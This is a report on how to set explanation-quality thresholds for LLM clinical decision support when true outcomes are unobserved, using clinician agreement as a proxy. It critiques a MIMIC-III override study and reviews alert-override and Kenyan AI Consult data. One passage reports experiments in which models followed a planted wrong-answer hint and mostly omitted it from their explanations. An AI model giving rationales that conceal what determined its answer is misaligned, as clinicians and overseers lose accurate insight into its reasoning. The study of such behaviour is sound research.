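# Setting explanation-quality thresholds from clinician agreement when true outcomes are unobserved

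## Explanation scores, thresholds and missing outcomes

Clinical decision support software advises clinicians about particular patients, for example by offering a likely diagnosis, a risk estimate or a suggested treatment. Many newer systems run on large language models and give a written rationale with the advice. Developers can score that rationale and have the system show the clinician only the recommendations that score above a cut-off, withholding the others or escalating them to a person. A good cut-off separates correct recommendations from wrong ones. To find it, developers need to know which past recommendations were correct, but often nobody does. Hospitals usually know which recommendations their clinicians accepted or rejected, so developers use those responses instead.

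### A diagnosis behind a gate

In one case from *Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis* (2025), a language model writes out its reasoning for a diagnosis of depression, and software scores that reasoning for grounding in diagnostic knowledge and for logic. The grounding score is 0.582. The logic score is 0 because the rationale lists only four symptoms, none of them core, while the DSM-5, the standard American psychiatric manual, requires five, including at least one core symptom. The combined score is 0.291, the simple average of the two.

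Suppose a clinic shows clinicians a diagnosis only if its rationale scores at least 0.5. A diagnosis of depression whose rationale scores 0.291 would be withheld. The clinic can't tell from the score whether the rule has stopped an error, because the patient is not depressed, or hidden a correct diagnosis, because the model left a symptom out of its rationale.

*DxDirector* describes a diagnostic system that halts when its safety score turns red, gives the clinician a summary of the facts and the risk criteria that matched, and waits for an acknowledgement. That system uses a risk score, whereas *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) applies a cut-off to the reasoning itself. An AI grader scored the reasoning of 17 models from 0 to 10, and six or above counted as high quality. The researchers checked 50 of the 1,008 gradings by hand. Such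 a check can establish that the grader applied the rubric properly, but not how many of the diagnoses whose reasoning scored six or above were wrong.

### What an explanation score can measure

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration propose four criteria for evaluating explanations. They test three of them on heatmaps, which colour the regions of an image that supposedly drove a model's output. They compared two heatmap methods, Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM, on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which had a lesion whose exact position was known.

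*Consistency* means that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations. When the researchers lowered the X-ray dose or rotated the image, the heatmaps shifted noticeably even though the detector's accuracy held steady. They use *plausibility* to mean how well the explanation matches what a human expert would point to. Ablation CAM overlapped the true lesions much better than Eigen CAM did. *Fidelity*, which most other researchers call faithfulness, is how well the explanation matches what actually produced the output. One test scrambles the model's learned parameters. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot have depended on them. Another test deletes the feature that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. *Usefulness* is whether clinicians do the task better or faster with the explanation.

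Lago and colleagues would test in that order because the first three criteria need only existing data, while usefulness needs medical professionals. A gate that decides whether to show a recommendation needs a score that software can compute for each case. Usefulness cannot provide one because it is measured by comparing people's performance over many cases. Lago and colleagues deliberately set no acceptance thresholds, leaving them to be defined and justified for each application.

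Plausibility also has a second, more common meaning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. This report uses both terms in these senses from here on. In the mammogram test, the researchers had placed the lesions themselves, so overlap with the lesion was close to a test of correctness. A written rationale on a ward has no such marker, so its plausibility score measures how good the text looks to a reader, human or artificial.

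Some rubrics include correctness in the score. *CLExEval* (2026) grades clinical rationales on seven dimensions, one of which is the accuracy of the final diagnosis. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* uses an AI judge that gives a single score, which the study describes as an ordinal proxy for clinical correctness and explanation quality together. The judge marked down an answer that named HIV-associated dementia when the patient had a different brain disease, although the reasoning was otherwise coherent. This works on a benchmark with an answer key, but without one the grader has to guess at correctness.

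### Plausible, faithful, correct

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) deliberately induced unfaithful explanations. They gave three commercial models from 2025 100 medical exam questions, adding a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" when B was wrong. The models chose the hinted option on 74%, 80% and 85% of questions. Two of them almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while the third, Claude, mentioned it about half the time. A clinician reading one of the explanations that left out the hint would see medical reasons for option B but no sign that the hint had led to the answer. An explicit hint is a crude manipulation, and models trained to follow instructions may treat it as an instruction, but the result shows that an explanation can omit what determined the answer.

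*Interpretable machine learning* (2019) recounts the standard example of a faithful explanation of a wrong answer, a model fitted to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. The model is additive, meaning that the predicted risk is a sum of separate contributions, one per feature, so anyone can read off the asthma term and see that asthma lowers the predicted risk. This describes the model accurately but is medically backwards, since patients with asthma are at higher risk of dying from pneumonia. The asthma patients in these records had all received aggressive care, and the care worked. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit first would have given patients with asthma lower priority.

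The quality of an explanation can differ from the correctness of the recommendation it supports, whether quality is judged by medical content or by faithfulness. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had three radiologists judge AI advice on chest X-rays and separately rate, from 1 to 7, how factually correct each explanation was. In one case the AI correctly identified aspiration but explained it badly. In another it wrongly suggested bleeding into the lung, but the radiologists rated its explanation highly.

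A threshold depends on how explanation scores relate to correctness across many cases, and the evidence on this differs by what the score measures. Kayser and colleagues found that wrong advice generally came with much less factually correct explanations, so a score for factual content would tend to be higher when the advice was right. The same radiologists judged both, however, which may have strengthened the association. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) found the opposite pattern for faithfulness. The study gave six models 150 medical exam questions, had each model name the five concepts behind its answer, deleted those concepts from the question one at a time, and counted how often the answer changed. The average share of deletions that changed the answer was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. A threshold that required a high score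 on this test would therefore hold back correct answers more often than wrong ones.

Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise afterwards. But it could also be that an easy question contains several clues to the same answer, so deleting one changes nothing, whereas a model that is already close to guessing changes its answer after any edit. The score did rise with the difficulty of the question, as this explanation predicts. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, give it some support. They changed the severity, a negation or the patient's age or sex in exam questions, and after 72.9% of these edits neither the rationale nor the answer reflected the change. But when two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, they judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. An unchanged answer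 is therefore weak evidence about how a model reasons. The rationale is more informative. In one example, it still discussed acute mountain sickness after the question had changed to chronic.

None of these tests observes a model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues that all measures of faithfulness are proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions across tasks and models. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reviews the available grading instruments and finds that faithfulness is their clearest gap. A developer who uses an existing rubric will mostly be scoring content and presentation, and will need data to find out whether that score separates right from wrong recommendations.

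### Two meanings of calibration

S is the explanation score, t is the threshold, and Y indicates whether the recommendation was right for the patient (Y = 1) or wrong (Y = 0). "Calibrating" the score can mean either of two tasks.

One job is to make a stated probability match a frequency. A score is calibrated in this sense if, among all recommendations that score 0.7, 70% are correct. The other is to choose t so that the gate achieves a target error rate, for instance so that at most 10% of the recommendations shown are wrong. In symbols, the developer wants Pr(Y = 0 | S ≥ t) ≤ 0.10. Take 1,000 invented recommendations whose correctness is known:

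| Score S | Recommendations | Correct | Share correct | Wrong among all shown, if t is the bottom of this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 300 | 285 | 95% | 15 of 300 (5%) |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 255 | 85% | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 140 | 70% | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| below 0.4 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 220 of 1,000 (22%) |

This score is a poor estimate of the probability that a recommendation is right. Recommendations that score around 0.7 are right 85% of the time, and those around 0.5 are right 70% of the time. The score still works as a gate, because a threshold of t = 0.6 meets the 10% target exactly. Relabelling the scores so that 0.7 becomes 0.85 would correct the probabilities without changing the order of the cases. If the threshold were moved to match, the gate would pass the same 600 recommendations.

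The target also conceals two things. The 10% is an average, and recommendations between 0.6 and 0.8 are wrong 15% of the time. And the gate withholds 400 recommendations, of which 240 were correct. Both kinds of calibration depend on the column headed "Correct", which is to say on Y. (Clinical papers also speak of trust calibration, as Rahman (2026) does in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. That is a property of the clinician, whose trust should match how well the system performs.)

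### Why nobody knows which recommendations were correct

Researchers can build an experiment in which the true outcome, Y, is known. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a trial with 259 clinicians in which the system withheld potentially harmful AI predictions in one arm. The investigators used the true diagnosis to decide which predictions to withhold, then added some noise to imitate a system that sometimes chooses wrongly. A working hospital cannot look up the true diagnosis in this way.

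Some conditions, such as depression, have diagnostic criteria but no definitive test, so the reference is another clinician's judgement. For other conditions, a test exists but is unavailable. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* notes that objective data to confirm a diagnosis are often limited in low- and middle-income countries. The diagnosis in the chart then has to serve as the truth. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* uses charted diagnoses this way, basing its override thresholds on discharge summaries from the intensive-care database MIMIC-III.

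Other outcomes become known only later. If a model predicts whether a patient will die within 60 days, nobody can confirm a prediction of survival until the 60 days have passed. If an AI classifies a lung nodule as harmless, confirmation may take years. The developer has to set a threshold before then, and may have replaced the model by the time the outcomes are known.

Treatment can also change the outcome, which is why the pneumonia records were misleading. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes how editors repaired a model with the same flaw by deleting the effect of asthma. They called this conservative, since one could argue that asthma should raise the predicted risk, but records of well-treated patients can't be used to determine by how much. Alerts can cause the same problem by prompting treatment. The tool that Rahman showed to intensive-care clinicians warns them up to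 eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. If the team acts on the warning and the patient stays stable, the chart looks just as it would after a false alarm.

Hospitals follow up only some patients, and the clinician's response often determines which ones. Suppose an AI suggests a blood clot in the lung for 100 patients. Clinicians agree in 70 cases and order scans, which confirm 56 clots. The AI was right for 80% of the patients scanned, but its accuracy across all 100 could be anywhere from 56% to 86%, because nobody scanned the other 30. Verification bias is the error that arises when the chance of checking a case depends on the response being evaluated. A gate that hides some suggestions adds to this bias, because clinicians cannot follow up suggestions they never see.

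### Agreement in place of correctness

One remedy is a *reviewed sample*, a limited number of cases in which clinicians judge whether the recommendation was correct without having seen the AI's output or the treating clinician's response. The blinding guards against automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation with too little scrutiny. The diagnostic trial in *From Tool to Teammate* used partial blinding, in which physicians read and graded answers without knowing whether a clinician or the AI had written them. A reviewer here would instead start from the patient's record and reach a diagnosis independently. The result is still expert judgement rather than an observed outcome, and reviewed samples stay small because they take specialist time.

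The clinician's response takes almost no effort to collect, because the software logs it. Let A denote agreement, with A = 1 if the clinician accepts the recommendation and A = 0 if the clinician overrides it, meaning rejects or replaces it. The developer wants to control Pr(Y = 0 | S ≥ t), the error rate among the recommendations shown, but takes the shortcut of substituting A for Y and controls Pr(A = 0 | S ≥ t), the override rate. In the table above, 600 recommendations passed the gate at 0.6, and 60 of them were wrong. Suppose the log for those 600 contains 60 overrides. The override rate would be 10% whether the clinicians caught all 60 errors or rejected 60 correct recommendations and accepted all 60 wrong ones.

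## A published example: override thresholds for diagnoses in MIMIC-III

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, the study that used charted diagnoses as the truth, judges a gate mainly by its override rate. Yunguo Yu of the health software company Zyter|TruCare and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic had a language model diagnose heart patients, scored each diagnosis, and set thresholds for accepting it. They report that their framework cut the override rate from 87.64% to 33.29%. These were *simulated overrides*, computed by a formula from the score and the threshold rather than made by clinicians.

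### How the rule works

The researchers took 6,689 adult cardiovascular cases from MIMIC-III, a database of records from patients admitted to a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Alibaba's language model Qwen 2.5 produced a diagnosis for each case without any extra training. It also gave a confidence percentage, based on evidence such as vital signs, laboratory results and the discharge summary, and graded the clarity of its explanation as low, moderate or high. The researchers call this grade *transparency*.

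Software then compared the model's diagnosis with the one recorded in the discharge summary. It used a sentence encoder, a program that turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The resulting similarity score is close to 1 for near-identical meanings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A weighted sum combines confidence, similarity and length:

S_final = (w_c × S_conf) + (w_s × S_sim) + (w_l × S_len)

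S_conf is the model's confidence, "normalized" to lie between 0.5 and 1.0. S_sim is the similarity score, with a minimum of 0.10. S_len is 1.0 if the diagnosis is between 30 and 100 characters long and 0.7 otherwise, because the researchers regard very short diagnoses as vague and very long ones as a possible sign of uncertainty. The weights and the threshold depend on the transparency grade:

| Self-rated transparency | Confidence weight (w_c) | Similarity weight (w_s) | Length weight (w_l) | Threshold |
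|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Moderate | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Low | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The rule accepts a diagnosis that scores at or above its threshold and overrides one that scores below it. Transparency determines which row of the table applies but does not add to the score. The researchers reason that a clear rationale adds trust, so a lower threshold is enough, while a weak rationale calls for more caution.

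That reasoning depends on the grade being a valid measure of explanation quality, but here the model graded its own explanations. Afolabi and colleagues found that a clear rationale can still be unfaithful. At best, the grade measures an explanation's plausibility, as rated by the model that wrote it.

### The reported override rates

The results break down by transparency and confidence as follows. Each cell gives the override rate and the number of diagnoses it refers to.

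| Transparency | Confidence 70–79% | Confidence 80–89% | Confidence 90–99% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% of 85 | 55.4% of 56 | 0% of 16 | 73.9% of 157 |
| Moderate | 98.4% of 62 | 49.9% of 3,182 | 7.7% of 51 | 49.3% of 3,307 |
| High | 100% of 1 | 42.3% of 1,059 | 1.4% of 2,165 | 14.9% of 3,225 |
| All | 99.3% of 148 | 48.1% of 4,243 | 1.7% of 2,298 | 33.29% of 6,689 |

Some of the published counts are inconsistent. The text gives 99 overrides among the 157 low-transparency diagnoses, which would be 63%, while the tables give 116, which matches the stated 73.9%. The text also gives 390 overrides, or 1.7%, among the 2,298 diagnoses in the top confidence band, but 390 would be 17%. The study's total of 2,227 overrides allows only 40 in that band, so 390 is probably an error. The nine inner cells add up to 6,677 cases, 12 short of the total. These discrepancies don't change the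 overall pattern.

Confidence accounts for most of the difference in override rates between transparency levels. The rates differ by 59 percentage points between low and high transparency overall, but by only 13 points within the 80–89% confidence band. The high-transparency group has a low override rate largely because two-thirds of its diagnoses are in the top confidence band, compared with fewer than 2% of the moderate group's. The two ratings were also never fully separate, because the model's output combined them and the researchers kept its label, "High Confidence", for the top transparency grade.

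### Why these overrides are simulated

The study counts a diagnosis as overridden if its S_final is below the threshold, and the override rate is the share of diagnoses that are overridden. The clinicians who treated these patients could not have responded to Qwen 2.5, which was released more than a decade after the last admission, and the methods describe no other clinicians reviewing its diagnoses.

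The researchers nevertheless discuss the results as clinical behaviour. They write that about a third of the diagnoses were overridden "upon clinical review", and they attribute the high rate for low transparency partly to "increased clinician skepticism". A chi-square test, which checks whether two categories vary together more than chance would explain, gave p < 0.0001 for the association between transparency and overrides. But the researchers had made the override rule depend on transparency, so the result is not evidence of how clinicians behave.

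Later accounts repeat the claim more strongly. Zyter|TruCare announced in a press release, *First-of-Its-Kind Study Reveals What It Takes for Physicians to Trust AI Diagnostics* (2025), that "physician override rates" had dropped from 87% to 33%. Yu (2026), in *Backcasting the Trust Gap*, cites the 33.3% and 1.7% figures as a sign that clinicians respond to confidence scores when they can see them, but no clinician in the study saw a score. A hospital that relied on these accounts might expect its physicians to accept about 98% of high-confidence diagnoses, but the study has no data on what physicians would accept.

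### Lowering the threshold lowers the override rate

For a fixed set of scored diagnoses, the simulated override rate at threshold t is Pr(S_final < t). Lowering t never raises this rate, so a developer can reach any override rate, including zero, by adjusting t without improving any diagnosis.

The invented table of 1,000 recommendations in the previous section illustrates the harm this can do. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the share of recommendations withheld from 70% to 20%. Measured by overrides, that looks like a large improvement, even though the share of wrong recommendations among those shown rises from 5% to 15%.

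The fall from 87.64% to 33.29% is a comparison of this kind. The higher figure comes from an early version of the rule. The researchers started with conservative thresholds, then repeatedly adjusted the thresholds, the similarity scoring and the handling of transparency. They also mention refining the model, but don't report how much each change contributed. Some of the fall may reflect better diagnoses, but the override rate alone can't show whether it does.

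The researchers describe looking for a balance between stopping incorrect suggestions and keeping correct ones, rather than simply minimising overrides, and they penalised false acceptances more heavily than overrides. That aim is sensible, and they had the data to pursue it, using the charted diagnosis as a stand-in for correctness. However, they don't report the size of the penalty, how many wrong diagnoses the final rule accepted, or how many right ones it rejected. They say the lower override rate reflects improved accuracy but give no accuracy figure. A table comparing the rule's decisions with an independent check of each diagnosis would have shown whether the thresholds worked. They also point out that loosening the acceptance criteria of medical software changes its risk profile and calls for verification before release, which is a good argument for reporting such a table.

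A supplement to a later study, posted in 2026, applies the same three thresholds to scores from three other Qwen models, but ties each threshold to how much patient data the model received instead of to the model's self-rating. It also tests whether calibrating the probabilities that go into the score changes the results. It uses isotonic regression, which replaces each raw probability with one closer to the observed frequency without reversing the order of any two cases. For one model, the expected calibration error (the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency) fell from 0.024 to 0.007, but the override rate at the 0.65 threshold changed little, from 3.49% to 3.57%.

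According to the supplement, calibration improved the probabilities but not the overrides. The average and spread of the composite scores barely changed, so about as many cases fell below 0.65 as before.

The supplement then lists the thresholds that would produce override rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. For the model just described, with the middle amount of data, these are 0.645, 0.650 and 0.655. The threshold for a 3% override rate is the score that 3% of cases fall below, so finding it doesn't require knowing whether any diagnosis was right.

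The original thresholds carried over poorly to new scores. In seven of the supplement's nine combinations of model and data level, they produced an override rate of 0.00%. With the fullest data, the gate accepted every case at the threshold of 0.55, whether or not it was right, and the threshold had to rise to between 0.71 and 0.74 to reject even a few per cent of cases.

### How the rule helps produce the transparency effect

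The researchers interpret the lower override rates at higher transparency as a benefit of explaining a diagnosis well. Yet the rule is more lenient toward diagnoses with a high transparency grade. Take a diagnosis with a confidence of 0.85, a similarity of 0.10 and a suitable length, and change only its grade:

| Transparency grade | Composite score | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.425 + 0.030 + 0.200 = 0.655 | 0.55 | Accept |
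| Moderate | 0.510 + 0.030 + 0.100 = 0.640 | 0.65 | Override |
| Low | 0.340 + 0.050 + 0.100 = 0.490 | 0.70 | Override |

The diagnosis is identical in all three rows. If the researchers had assigned the grades at random, diagnoses graded low would still tend to have more overrides than those graded high. The 13-point difference within the 80–89% confidence band therefore includes an effect that the researchers built in.

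There may also be a real effect. The model's explanations might be clearer when the record contains better evidence, and those diagnoses might then match the chart more often. The researchers could have tested this without the weights or thresholds by comparing how often diagnoses matched the chart at each transparency grade, within narrow bands of confidence.

### The recorded diagnosis is part of the score

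The similarity term compares the model's diagnosis with the one in the discharge summary, which a clinician writes at the end of the stay. The study also uses that discharge diagnosis as its reference standard, so the rule uses the answer it is supposed to predict. A diagnosis scores higher when it resembles that answer, and the study then presents the lower override rate as better alignment with clinicians' judgement.

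A system in use doesn't have this information, because nobody has written the discharge summary yet when a clinician needs a diagnosis. If the final diagnosis were already available, software could compare the proposed diagnosis with it directly and wouldn't need a composite score.

Suppose a clinic adopted the published rule without the similarity term and used confidence as it stands. A low-transparency diagnosis could score at most 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, so none would reach the threshold of 0.70. A moderate-transparency diagnosis of suitable length would need a confidence of about 92%, which would exclude nearly all the moderate diagnoses in the study. A high-transparency diagnosis of suitable length would pass at 70% confidence or higher. Whether a diagnosis passed would then depend almost entirely on how the model graded its own explanation. The clinic could choose new weights and thresholds,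 but it could not use the published override rates to predict how they would perform.

In the press release, Yu describes the similarity check with the question "how close is it to what the doctor already knows?" This suggests a workable version in which the clinician enters a provisional diagnosis and the software compares the model's diagnosis with it. This check would mostly pass suggestions that repeat the clinician's diagnosis, while those that could correct a mistaken clinician would score lower because they differ from it.

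Text similarity is also an imperfect way to judge whether two diagnoses match. Diagnoses that differ in one clinically important word can have similar encodings, while two names for the same condition may have dissimilar ones. The researchers suggest that versions for other specialties could compare diagnoses using standard medical vocabularies instead. This would reduce the problem, but the recorded diagnosis would still not be available any earlier.

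### A diagnosis that the formula should accept

The published formula also doesn't reproduce the published rates, at least on its most direct reading. Consider a high-transparency diagnosis with a confidence of 0.85, the minimum similarity of 0.10 and the lower length score of 0.7:

(0.50 × 0.85) + (0.30 × 0.10) + (0.20 × 0.7) = 0.425 + 0.030 + 0.140 = 0.595

This score is above the threshold of 0.55, so the rule accepts a diagnosis that barely resembles the one in the chart. The researchers write that high self-ratings cannot compensate for low similarity, but in this example a high self-rating does. With the same inputs and a moderate grade, the score would be 0.610, below the threshold of 0.65.

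The least favourable high-transparency diagnosis between 80% and 89% confidence has a confidence of 0.80, scores 0.570 and passes. The formula should therefore accept every diagnosis in this group, but the study reports 448 overrides among 1,059 such diagnoses (42.3%).

One possible explanation is the rescaling of confidence, for which the researchers give no formula. The reported confidences all lie between 70% and 99%. If the software stretched that range to run from 0.5 to 1.0, a confidence of 85% would become about 0.76, and the example would score 0.549 and just miss the threshold. But this rescaling would cause overrides only for diagnoses of unsuitable length with low similarity and a confidence of about 85% or less. More than two-fifths of the diagnoses in the band would have to fit that description, although the researchers say that well-formed diagnoses often had a suitable length.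 The rescaling also wouldn't explain the 1.4% override rate in the top band, because every diagnosis there would still pass.

The similarity minimum could also explain the overrides in both bands. The worked example treats 0.10 as a floor, so any lower value counts as 0.10. But the researchers also call it a "cut-point", which could mean that the rule rejects every diagnosis with a similarity below 0.10, whatever its total score. For this to explain the results, 42.3% of high-transparency diagnoses would have to fall below the cut-point at 80–89% confidence but only 1.4% at 90–99%, which is a very steep change. If so, many of the simulated overrides in the lower band reflect only a mismatch between the model's diagnosis and the chart.

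Both explanations could be partly right, and the published description doesn't show which is. The researchers present their weights and thresholds as "fully specified for straightforward deployment", but a developer implementing them would still have to guess how to rescale confidence and what to do with low similarity. Those choices could determine the result in hundreds of cases.

### The planned comparison with physicians

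The researchers call the work a proof of concept and acknowledge several limitations. The model rated its own transparency, which may have introduced bias, so they want experts to rate it in future. The data are retrospective, come from a single database and cover only cardiovascular disease, and the scoring system may be too complex to run smoothly in a live clinical workflow. They don't mention the score's use of the recorded diagnosis as a limitation, or list the absence of clinicians' responses as a separate one.

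The researchers plan to compare the rule's override rates with those of physicians in real time. Similar overall rates would be weak evidence for the rule, because the rule and the physicians could each reject a third of the diagnoses without rejecting the same ones. A case-by-case comparison would show whether the rule predicts which diagnoses physicians reject. The researchers also want to adjust the thresholds continuously using clinicians' feedback. The thresholds would then depend on real overrides instead of simulated ones, and on whatever leads physicians to accept or reject a diagnosis.

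## What a clinician's approval or override records

For each recommendation, a log usually records that the clinician accepted it, modified it (for example, by ordering the suggested drug at a lower dose), rejected it, or did not respond. Agreement, A, can only be 1 or 0, so a developer has to decide how to count modifications and missing responses before computing an agreement rate.

Clinicians can leave far more answers unrated than rated. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied a language model built into the health records of an academic medical centre, where staff could click thumbs up or thumbs down after each answer. Staff rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. Residents used the system often but seldom rated it, while nurses rated a much larger share of the answers they received. A threshold based on these ratings would give nurses'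 opinions too much weight relative to how much they used the system.

The ratings also depended on more than the quality of the answer. Unell and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, before the model answered, whether the user would give a thumbs down. Its AUROC, the probability of ranking a random rejected case above a random accepted one, was 0.719, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the user's role, the department and the choice of model raised the AUROC by 16.3% compared with using the question's text alone. Some of this improvement may reflect differences in accuracy, since two models were in use and departments ask different questions. But the researchers describe rejection as a noisy sign that the user found an answer unhelpful, which can happen when the answer is correct but doesn't suit the user's style or situation.

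An approval or override doesn't record the clinician's reason or whether the clinician read the explanation. It also doesn't show whether the clinician was responding to the recommendation or to its rationale. A clinician may reject a correct diagnosis because the rationale cites an irrelevant blood test, or accept a wrong one because the rationale looks well sourced. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians resisted 92% of wrong advice that lacked a supporting citation but only 35% of wrong advice that had one.

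### Overridden medication alerts

Most research on overrides concerns medication alerts, which appear when a prescription breaks a fixed rule, for instance by combining two drugs that interact. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts on average. Where researchers checked the overrides against guidelines and patients' charts, they judged between 29.4% and 100% appropriate. The ranges are wide even within one type of alert:

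| Alert type | Override rate | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

Clinicians can have good reason to override most alerts. In the review's data on drug-interaction alerts, intensive-care clinicians studied by Wong and colleagues overrode 91.9%, and reviewers judged 82% of those overrides appropriate. Outpatient clinicians studied by Nanji and colleagues overrode fewer alerts, 60.2%, but only 12% of their overrides were appropriate.

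Some clinicians who override an alert partly agree with it. Two of the most common reasons clinicians gave for overriding interaction alerts were "will monitor as recommended" and "will adjust the dose as recommended". These clinicians kept the prescription but followed part of the advice, yet their overrides are logged the same way as those of clinicians who dismissed it.

The lowest average in the review, 29.4%, comes from Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. They studied 36 primary care practices affiliated with two American teaching hospitals, where an alert appeared if a drug or its dose was unsuitable for a patient with poor kidney function. Over three years, prescribers overrode 3,221 of the 4,120 alerts (78.2%).

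To find out how many of these overrides were justified, the researchers sampled 300 from prescribers who had received more than 20 alerts, taking 200 from the most frequent overriders and 100 from the rest. A reviewer checked the trend in each patient's kidney function over six months, whether the record supported the stated reason, and whether the prescriber had already tried substitute drugs. A physician then reviewed each case. The two agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They judged 85 of the 289 overrides they could assess appropriate. The share judged appropriate was nearly the same among the most frequent overriders (28.4%) as among the others (31.6%).

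The prescribers' stated reasons were a poor guide to why an override was appropriate. Most prescribers chose "patient has tolerated this drug in the past", but the reviewers sometimes struggled to find evidence for this in the chart, even when the override was appropriate. Prescribers cited new evidence for the therapy in 20 cases. The reviewers judged eight of these appropriate, but for different reasons: the patient's kidney function was close to the cut-off, or the prescriber had first tried a substitute or a minimal dose. A log with a reason field would have recorded the wrong reason for these eight overrides.

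Treating acceptance as correctness could understate how often the kidney alerts were right. Prescribers accepted 21.8% of them. If the sample represents all 3,221 overrides, and an inappropriate override means that the alert was right, then about 2,274 of the overridden alerts were right. Nobody reviewed the 899 accepted alerts, so between 55% and 77% of all alerts could have been right. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the sample came from only 35 heavily alerted prescribers. The reviewers also knew that the prescriber had overridden the alert, and why, so they were less independent than reviewers of a blinded sample would be.

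The rates themselves shouldn't be applied to AI recommendations. A medication alert uses a fixed rule to flag an order the clinician has already chosen, often a renewal of a drug the patient has taken for years. An AI system may suggest a diagnosis or treatment the clinician hasn't considered and write a rationale specific to that patient.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has the most detailed recent data on how clinicians respond to AI advice. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check a clinician's notes during the visit and rate them green, yellow or red. Green means no concern, and yellow means a moderate concern that the clinician can choose to read about. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before changing the decision or leaving it as it is. The software then checks any changes and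 assigns a new colour.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison of 39,849 visits in a study that OpenAI funded and helped to run. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and ran it in "shadow mode" for the other half, generating alerts that nobody saw. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the last check in at least one category was still red.

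At first this share was 35–40% in both groups. The control group never saw the alerts, so the tool was evidently making little difference. The researchers write that the rate could be high because clinicians didn't see the alerts, didn't read them, or chose not to act on them. Only the last is a judgement about the advice, but all three leave the same entry in the log.

Penda then made the tool more reliable, coached clinicians to use it, and told each of them their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the control group. A developer couldn't tell from the log alone whether the alerts had become better or clinicians were trying to improve their ranking. The additional agreement does seem to have helped. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to found 4.3% fewer treatment errors in the AI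 group than in the control group before the coaching began, and 12.7% fewer afterward.

Clinicians gave thumbs ratings to 12.5% of 155,450 AI responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive, although the same clinicians left at least a fifth of visits in red. The two measures are compatible because clinicians could also rate green and yellow responses, but a developer would set very different thresholds depending on which one counted as agreement.

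Alert colour was somewhat related to diagnostic errors but not to errors in the choice of tests. Physician reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits whose last diagnosis check was red, 35.3% of those left in yellow and 20.5% of those left in green. Errors were therefore more common when the diagnosis was left in red, but the reviewers found no clinically meaningful diagnostic error in more than half of those visits. These figures include control visits, where the clinician had no alert to override, and pairs of reviewers agreed only modestly about which diagnoses were wrong (kappa 0.23).

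*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later trial of the same tool, randomised 103 clinical officers, the cadre that provides most primary care in Kenya, to work with or without AI Consult. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

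The agreement rate is 76.8% if partial adherence counts as agreement and 19.5% if it counts as an override. Both figures are well below the panel's 91.8%, and the choice between them matters more than most threshold adjustments would.

The panel also judged whether clinicians were justified in following or not following the advice, and found 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in 232 cases and followed it fully in 195, so at least 289 of the unjustified decisions involved following only part of it. Clinicians who took part of the advice probably often left out something that the panel thought important.

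Patients did not clearly benefit, despite the panel's approval. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. Advice can be appropriate without changing what happens to a patient within 14 days, so a panel's judgement that advice is appropriate doesn't show that it improves outcomes.

### Four responses to sepsis advice

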